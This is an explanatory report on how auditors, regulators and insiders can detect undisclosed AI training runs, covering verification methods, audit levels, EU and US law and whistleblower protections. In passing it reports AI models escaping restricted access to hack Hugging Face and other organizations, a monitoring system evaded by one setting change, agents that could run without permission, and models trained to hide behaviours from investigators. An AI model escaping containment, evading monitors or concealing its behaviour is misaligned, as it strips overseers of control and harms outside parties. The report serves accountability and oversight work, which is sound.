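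Investigators can sometimes also tell what a model has unlearned. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports identifying unlearned examples with up to 99% accuracy in a study of 258 models. According to a project report by Mou, this result required the models' weights, and methods that used only the models' answers barely beat chance.

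Access to weights was less useful for finding hidden behaviors. On the models in *AuditBench* that were easiest to investigate, tools that examined or changed activations raised the investigating agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool and stopped asking questions that would have revealed the behavior. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

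Tests of whether one model was derived from another work best with access to the models' weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, including those with models that had undergone long fine-tuning.

Their method relies on the units in a network layer having no natural order. If two models began training from separate random weights, there is no reason for the seventeenth unit in one to resemble the seventeenth in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but usually leaves them in the same positions. The researchers can therefore measure how closely the two models' units match, shuffle the units of one model many times, and count how often a shuffled version matches just as well.

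This gives the test a known false-alarm rate, which the fingerprint in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu lacked. If the researchers accept only matches that would occur by chance 1% of the time, they should wrongly link about one in 100 unrelated pairs. That rate depends on assumptions about how developers built and trained the models, and it doesn't hold if someone has deliberately disguised one of them. Zhu and colleagues developed another test for those cases, which reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments but has no exact false-alarm rate.

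If Cursor had released its model's weights, a test of whether one model was derived from another could have identified the base model Cursor didn't name. But such a test shows only that two models are related, not what training took place between them.

### With two checkpoints to compare

An investigator with checkpoints from before and after a training run can see immediately whether the weights changed, but working out what the training was for is harder.

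Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a single subject or task, often leaves detectable traces in a model's activations. They gave a model the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average difference between its activations over the first few words. They translated this difference into related words, and also added an exaggerated version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote.

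One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. The difference produced words such as "culinary," even though the web text was unrelated to baking. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote something resembling a cake recipe.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. An AI agent with access to these traces, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model, identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the traces also identified details better, earning one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

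In a smaller test, the method still worked when the earlier checkpoint came from before the model's general training as a chatbot. An investigator may therefore not need the checkpoint from immediately before the hidden run.

The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text. Broad training to make a model a better chatbot left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained research models may be unrealistically easy to investigate, a concern that also applies to *AuditBench*.

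### With training data and logs

A cooperative developer can try to prove how it made a checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues assume that auditors will have tools for checking such proofs at the higher AI Assurance Levels they propose. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents an early version, building on a broader plan for monitoring large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order it used them, the code, and checkpoints saved during training.

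The auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the weights match. They will not match exactly, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic build up, so the auditor must allow for some error. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats only a few segments.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and saved a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. Suppose an auditor repeats two segments chosen at random. If the developer used undisclosed data in nine of the 18, the chance of choosing at least one of those is

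1 − (9/18 × 8/17) ≈ 0.76

If the developer used undisclosed data in only one segment, the chance of catching it falls to 2 in 18, or about 11%. An unusually large change in the weights can help the auditor choose which segment to repeat. But the researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

Another test requires less computation. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, so if the transcript lists certain articles immediately before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict them better than comparable articles it has never seen. Testing 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. The pattern also appeared in models with up to 1 billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models.

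This test exposes fabricated entries well, such as articles that the developer lists but never used. It cannot detect missing entries, because an auditor cannot test how well a model predicts an article that nobody has mentioned. Repeating a segment of training can reveal missing data because the resulting weights will not match the developer's.

The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training. This is a serious gap because developers now use it heavily. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have shown that developers can forge training logs in some settings. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still described experimental tests of these methods as limited.

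### Where proofs of training stand in late 2026

Researchers have since reduced the computing resources such checks need, but have not shown that they work for the largest models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a small fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and repeats some steps at random. Each signed record depends on the one before it, so changing the file later breaks the chain. On a model with 2 billion weights, the method slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

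Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a developer used a particular text. But in the practical version, they rely on a signing program that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume that the developer cannot tamper with it. An auditor who suspected fraud might not want to rely on that assumption.

Repeating training steps is also still difficult when the auditor has different chips. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this by comparing the changes that the data would make to the weights at each step, while allowing for the small differences that honest users of different hardware would see.

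Cryptography offers stronger guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, so a developer could keep its weights secret. But proving every step of training is slow. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, and full training changes far more weights than training an adapter does.

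A developer can save time by proving something about the finished checkpoint rather than the training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes these two approaches. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer first commits to a checkpoint so that it cannot substitute another. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds. The proof does not show how the developer trained the checkpoint.

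Even a perfect proof of how a developer made one checkpoint would not reveal the developer's other training runs. To find those, an auditor needs to know how all the developer's chips were used.

### What compute accounting can and can't find

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month, it offers

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

A fine-tuning run that uses 100 chips for 20 hours takes 2,000 chip-hours, or about 0.03% of the cluster's total for the month. Chips break down, sit idle between jobs and restart after errors, so a developer's monthly figures will rarely add up exactly. If the auditor can account for the cluster's time to within 1%, the uncertainty is 72,000 chip-hours, enough to hide 36 such runs.

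A large run is much harder to hide. One that occupies 2,000 chips for the whole month uses 1.44 million chip-hours, or 20% of the total, which is too much to mistake for idle time. Compute accounting is therefore a reasonable way to look for a secret large model, though it works poorly for finding secret fine-tuning.

A complete list of jobs would include even a 2,000 chip-hour run, but the auditor would need assurance that nobody had deleted an entry. One proposal is for the chips themselves to occasionally save and sign snapshots of the weights in their memory, or short codes computed from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to five years away.

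### Which methods would work on the virology model

In the hypothetical virology example, the developer did not disclose three failed unlearning attempts or the coding fine-tuning that followed the successful attempt. The table shows what each method could reveal.

| Method | Later fine-tuning | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the released model | Only indirectly, if virology knowledge returned | No |
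| Detecting signs of unlearning | No | No |
| Testing descent | No | No |
| Comparing the tested checkpoint with the released model | Yes | No |
| Proving every training step behind the released model | Yes | No |
| Proving the released model's results on virology text | Only indirectly, if the results were worse than reported | No |
| Adding up chip-hours | No | No |
| Checking a complete list of jobs | Yes | Yes, as runs to explain |

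Signs of unlearning in the released model would only confirm what the developer had already disclosed. A descent test would link the released model to the tested checkpoint, as expected, but would not show that anyone had trained it in between.

Comparing the two checkpoints is the simplest way to find the later fine-tuning, and if that training was narrow enough, the activations might also show that it was about coding. The auditor would need to confirm that it had the checkpoint that passed the virology test. The developer could allow this by publishing, at the time of the test, a short code computed from the checkpoint's file, since any other file would give a different code.

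A proof of training would also expose the fine-tuning, because the recorded steps would not produce the released weights if that run were left out. If the coding team had used reinforcement learning, the auditor would need a newer method than the 2023 one.

The failed attempts did not change the released model, so even if the developer honestly proved every step that produced it, the proof would omit them. A complete list of jobs would show four similar runs from the same starting checkpoint, but not why the developer discarded three of them. If the developer had kept the checkpoints from those three runs, the auditor could check them for signs of unlearning and repeat the virology test. If it had deleted them, the auditor would have to rely on saved test results, much as OpenAI relied on its own records when it scanned its past runs.

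## What auditors and regulators of AI developers can see

The most reliable ways to find undisclosed training require access to a developer's checkpoints, training data or complete list of jobs. Outsiders can get this access only if the developer agrees or the law entitles them to it. In 2026 several developers let outside reviewers into their systems, and two let them into their offices. European regulators also gained the power to demand documents. But most of the reviewers were studying how models behave and how developers monitor them, not checking which training runs had taken place.

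### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much an audit of an AI developer can establish. At each higher level, auditors see more, stay longer and rely less on what the developer tells them. The costs in the table are very rough estimates, and the dates are when the researchers thought each level might become feasible. For the top two levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

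| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible | Undisclosed training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Questioning several versions of a model; written statements about training; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Misses them |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs and data; records of how chips were allocated; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Misses them |
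| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All weights and training data; detailed logs and compute accounting; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Finds major ones, if compute accounting is adequate |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Finds even fairly small ones |

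An AAL-1 auditor would take most of what the company says at face value. The auditor might discover that a model can write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its stated policy, but would not find out if staff ignored the policy in practice.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff about how they really make decisions. They can catch sloppy work and companies that report only their most favorable results, but they still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. These auditors see records of how the company used its chips, but Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust.

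In the invented virology example, an AAL-2 audit might catch the later fine-tuning, because auditors at this level check that the model they examined is the one the company released. The three failed unlearning attempts would be harder to find, since a random sample of 60 from 1,000 logged runs would have only about a 17% chance of including any of them. Asking for every run that started from the same checkpoint would work much better, unless the developer had left the failures out of the log.

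An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision in the company, and someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such an auditor might conclude there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. The coding team's fine-tuning would probably fall below any such threshold. An AAL-3 audit could also fail if several parties colluded or someone tampered with the monitoring equipment.

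AAL-4 uses ideas from arms-control treaty inspections. Auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing power. The remaining risks would be unforeseen evasion methods and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

### What outside reviewers have received

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have only questioned a model before its release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behavior, examined an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version. The same year, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some safeguards switched off, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)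 looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Tests like these show what a particular version can do, but not what other versions exist.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American nonprofit, has gone further by reviewing developers' own arguments about risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first such review of Anthropic, examined the company's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic provided an unredacted draft and internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR had to assume that many of the answers were in good faith, and warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

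For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support this. A staff survey, for example, had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader with only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have spotted the miscount.

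The broadest of these reviews is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation very hard to stop.

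None of the companies could veto the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact its confidential information. Until a company had approved some of that information for release, it could also leave without any public notice. If a fifth company had joined and quit before then, readers would not have known. By contrast, investors learned that EY had resigned as Supermicro's auditor.

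METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant to its conclusions. It stood by its findings but said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

### Reviewers inside the building

Charnock and colleagues describe two cases of "embedded assessment", in which outsiders worked inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic used to monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so it was much less likely to check that activity. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

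The second case followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were supposed to have restricted internet access broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They questioned staff about how OpenAI had assembled the data and asked for a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly access data about OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

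According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, when many of the key events leading to the attack took place. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report for what happened before and after.

None of these reviews tried to determine which training runs a developer had done. Redwood's review of OpenAI's accidental grading of written reasoning was closer to that subject, but Redwood did not independently examine the training records either.

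Charnock and colleagues want developers to host outside evaluators continuously. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They could help find missing entries, because on site they can compare what the company tells them with what they see. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. The proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, so it would need to be extended to include checking a full list of training runs.

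### Whether the 2026 dates held

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by the middle of 2026. Reviewers have since had several kinds of access that such an audit involves, such as confidential documents, staff interviews and live systems, but none of METR's reviews was a complete AAL-2 audit. The embedded assessments covered a narrow range of activity and lasted days or weeks, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months. The forecast may still be right, because an audit can be feasible before anyone carries it out.

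Protection of secrets, which the researchers considered a condition for AAL-2, has improved. As of January, evaluators had used secure computing environments only on small models that were not commercial products. In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in such an environment, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI and Google approved the code in advance, then put encrypted questions and weights into a protected part of Google's system. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the run. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The method lets an auditor ask questions that a developer can't prepare for, but it tests only a model's answers.

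Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks optimistic. Continuous embedded assessments would meet part of the requirement, but auditors would also need compute accounting based on records that nobody could secretly change, and the tools for this are still experimental. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

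### The European Union's powers and the research exemption

The European Commission has stronger legal powers over AI developers than any American state described here. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, examine the model itself, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

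A developer can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so leaving a training run out of a reply could break the law even if the developer had no duty to announce the run when it happened. The AI Office would still have to ask the right question and discover that the answer was incomplete.

The AI Act also requires developers to document how they trained a model, including their methods, main design choices, data and computing power. For the most capable models, the documentation must also cover fine-tuning and other adaptations. The AI Office can ask to see it, but the public receives only a summary of the training data. The developer of the virology model would probably have to record its coding fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether a general description of the training process would have to mention three discarded attempts.

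The first test of these powers concerns security. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered issues such as security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not mention training records.

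The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the incidents took place during companies' internal tests. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into the systems of real organizations, even though the companies may not have planned to test them on real targets.

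The breadth of the exemption also matters for hidden training. If it is broad, a developer could argue that a model it never released, or an unlearning attempt it discarded, was only research. That argument would be weaker if the developer cited the successful attempt as evidence that a released model was safe, because the AI Office could then say it needed to see the failed attempts to judge that evidence.

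### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

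SB 53 does not require a developer to list its training runs, and it does not create inspectors with a right to look for them. A developer has to add up the computing power it used for original training and later fine-tuning to know whether the law covers a model, but it does not have to publish the total.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The developer of the virology model could keep quiet about its failed attempts without breaking a disclosure rule, but it could face a penalty if it knowingly told the public that testing had shown the released model to be safe when it had tested only an earlier checkpoint.

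New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to SB 53 and compares both with a law that Illinois passed in July. The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

| Law | Starts | Training steps a developer must disclose | Maximum penalty |
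|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office's powers began in August 2026 | A description of the training process, to the AI Office on request | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None specifically | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None specifically | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
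| Illinois act | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None specifically | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The maximum penalty for a first violation in these states is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. That is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on computing, though the bad publicity might.

Illinois auditors will have a right to the material they need, but they will check whether the developer followed its own published plan. If the plan doesn't require staff to record failed unlearning attempts, omitting them from the records won't count against the developer. The developer can also redact the report, for instance to protect trade secrets, before sending it to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

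### Voluntary federal reviews

The US government has relied on developers' cooperation. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, as Newsday (2026) reported. In September, a group of organizations complained in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government was keeping the details of this process confidential. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what officials ask to see.

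Later that month, developers and the White House agreed on an accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check companies' safety controls. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified or what makes an auditor independent. A firm that had helped design a developer's controls might therefore be allowed to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

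### Whether audits should look for deception

Some people think auditors should exclude deliberate deception from their scope and say so openly. Brundage and colleagues' short-term advice has much the same effect, though they don't propose a permanent exclusion. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading ones, and they expect audits at both levels to miss most fraud.

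The best argument for this approach is that many problems are honest mistakes, like the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and an audit that could catch many of them is affordable now. The tools for detecting determined fraud at a large developer are not ready, so insisting on them would leave developers unaudited in the meantime.

The opposing view is that an audit is worth relying on only if the auditor can catch a company that lies. A dishonest developer could welcome an AAL-1 audit, knowing the auditor won't search for missing training runs, and then advertise the favorable result. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, which would repeat the expectation gap in financial auditing.

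More access is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An auditor can spend months in a developer's offices and still see only the runs that staff chose to record. Who chooses the evaluator also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues for a new body to fund and accredit evaluators, on the grounds that companies still either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do.

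The level of assurance someone needs depends on how they plan to use the result. A business choosing a coding assistant may only need to know that the developer is reasonably careful. A government checking whether a rival country has kept a promise not to train a dangerous model must assume the rival might cheat. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are that high.

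Auditors could also do more about deception without waiting for AAL-4. They could choose which runs to examine without warning the developer, as the inspectors in Gujarat did with repeat pollution measurements. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would rule out the silent exit METR offered.

Less thorough audits are useful because they can catch errors, but a favorable result is very weak evidence that a developer has disclosed all its training. Auditors should say this next to their conclusion. For the virology model, an AAL-1 auditor would have to write that it accepted the developer's count of unlearning runs without verifying it.

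## What staff, journalists, investors, suppliers and courts could reveal

An auditor who has to accept a developer's count of its unlearning runs could learn more from one of the engineers who launched them. People outside the audit can expose a hidden run only if they see evidence of it, they have a reason to speak, and the company can't silence them. Someone with power or an audience must also take them seriously.

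### Who inside a developer would know

In the invented virology example, the engineers who launched the four unlearning runs know that three failed. The staff who graded the virology test probably know too, because they saw three bad scores. The coding team knows about the later fine-tuning but may never read the removal documentation, and the person who wrote it may never have heard of the coding run. The published account can therefore be false without any one employee knowing it.

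A large training run is much harder to keep secret within a small group. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so other teams notice that they can't get any. Staff also have to gather the data, replace broken machines and approve the cost.

Developers limit what their employees can see, partly to protect secrets from rivals and foreign spies. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one model had to check that colleagues belonged to the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Such rules also mean that fewer employees could notice and report falsified records.

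Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 40 people know and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If only five know, it is about 10%. In practice, employees do not decide independently, since one dismissal can deter a whole team from reporting.

Inside information has already revealed a case where a developer didn't use its computing power as promised. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Questioning ChatGPT could not have revealed this. But many employees could notice a team's share of the total, while a single run is much easier to miss.

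### Confidentiality agreements and dismissals

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

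Kokotajlo's dispute was over a promise not to criticize a company. Winning it did not release anyone from the separate promise to keep the company's secrets, such as training logs. Developers have good reasons to require secrecy, since a leaked log could help a competitor and leaked weights could help a criminal. But the same secrecy agreement also covers evidence that a developer made a false statement.

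OpenAI parted ways with three employees in the fall of 2026, saying an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). All three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't judge whether this was whistleblowing or carelessness. Either way, their former colleagues have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to an outside safety group.

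Retaliation is especially hard to prove when the company gives an unrelated reason. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false." Either side could be right. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that this uncertainty is a warning to everyone still at the company.

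### Opinions and documents in the 2026 resignations

David Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was therefore unusually well placed to know what the company left out of them. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough."

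David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI, said the company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. His main argument was that this approach guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He repeated his criticism of the company's culture in an NPR interview (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

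Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

Press accounts of both resignations describe opinions, not internal documents, and neither person is reported to have identified an undisclosed training run. Robinson pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. Other researchers can't check an opinion about a company's culture the way they could check a log.

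This may reflect the agreements these people signed more than what they know. Someone can call a culture broken without revealing a secret, but a list of failed runs would almost certainly be confidential. Adam Rosendorff, the Theranos laboratory director, was useful to a reporter because he gave exact details that two colleagues could confirm. A regulator or court that asked a former report writer for equally exact details might learn far more than readers of an essay can.

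### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53 bans misleading safety statements, and an older labor law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the two laws together protect any employee who reports such a statement. In the virology example, an engineer could tell the state attorney general that the developer had tested only an earlier checkpoint.

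An engineer who knows only about the three failed attempts has much weaker protection, because leaving them out may not break any law. SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full text, limits this protection to "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger resulting from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three failed attempts followed by a passing test would rarely meet that standard.

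SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the bill's late changes. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A contractor who graded all four virology tests would have to rely for protection on another law, or on a court deciding that the contractor was really an employee.

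Covered employees can take these concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to a journalist. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymous totals once a year. A report could therefore lead to a correction without the public learning who made the report or what it contained.

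Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who used the channel, especially if few employees have access to it.

SB 53 is stronger once a dispute reaches court. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This would help an employee whose employer gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large," but the employee can also sue for damages, which is a more serious threat.

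New York's original RAISE Act had its own whistleblower protections for employees, contractors and corporate officers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers removed them in March 2026, before the act could take effect. The loss is limited because, according to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person and nobody has broken a law.

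The European Union has the reporting channel best suited to exposing hidden training. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send the AI Office an anonymous report with documents attached, then answer questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to respond within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office can demand a developer's records, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and an engineer could tell it by sending the names of four unlearning runs.

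Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. It covers employees, contractors and suppliers, though some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took proper action. But according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract can still send a log to the AI Office, but can't count on EU law for protection against being fired.

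No US federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee the day he introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section on whistleblowers.

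Grassley's bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to involve a broken law or put 50 people at risk. The bill would compensate staff for retaliation but not pay them for reporting. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends that Congress also protect people who go public when other channels have failed and ban confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting.

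None of these laws pays a reward, although Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where rewards are more often available. The SEC's program does pay rewards, and it covers violations of securities law at any kind of company. If the SEC collects more than $1 million because of someone's information, that person can receive 10% to 30% of it.

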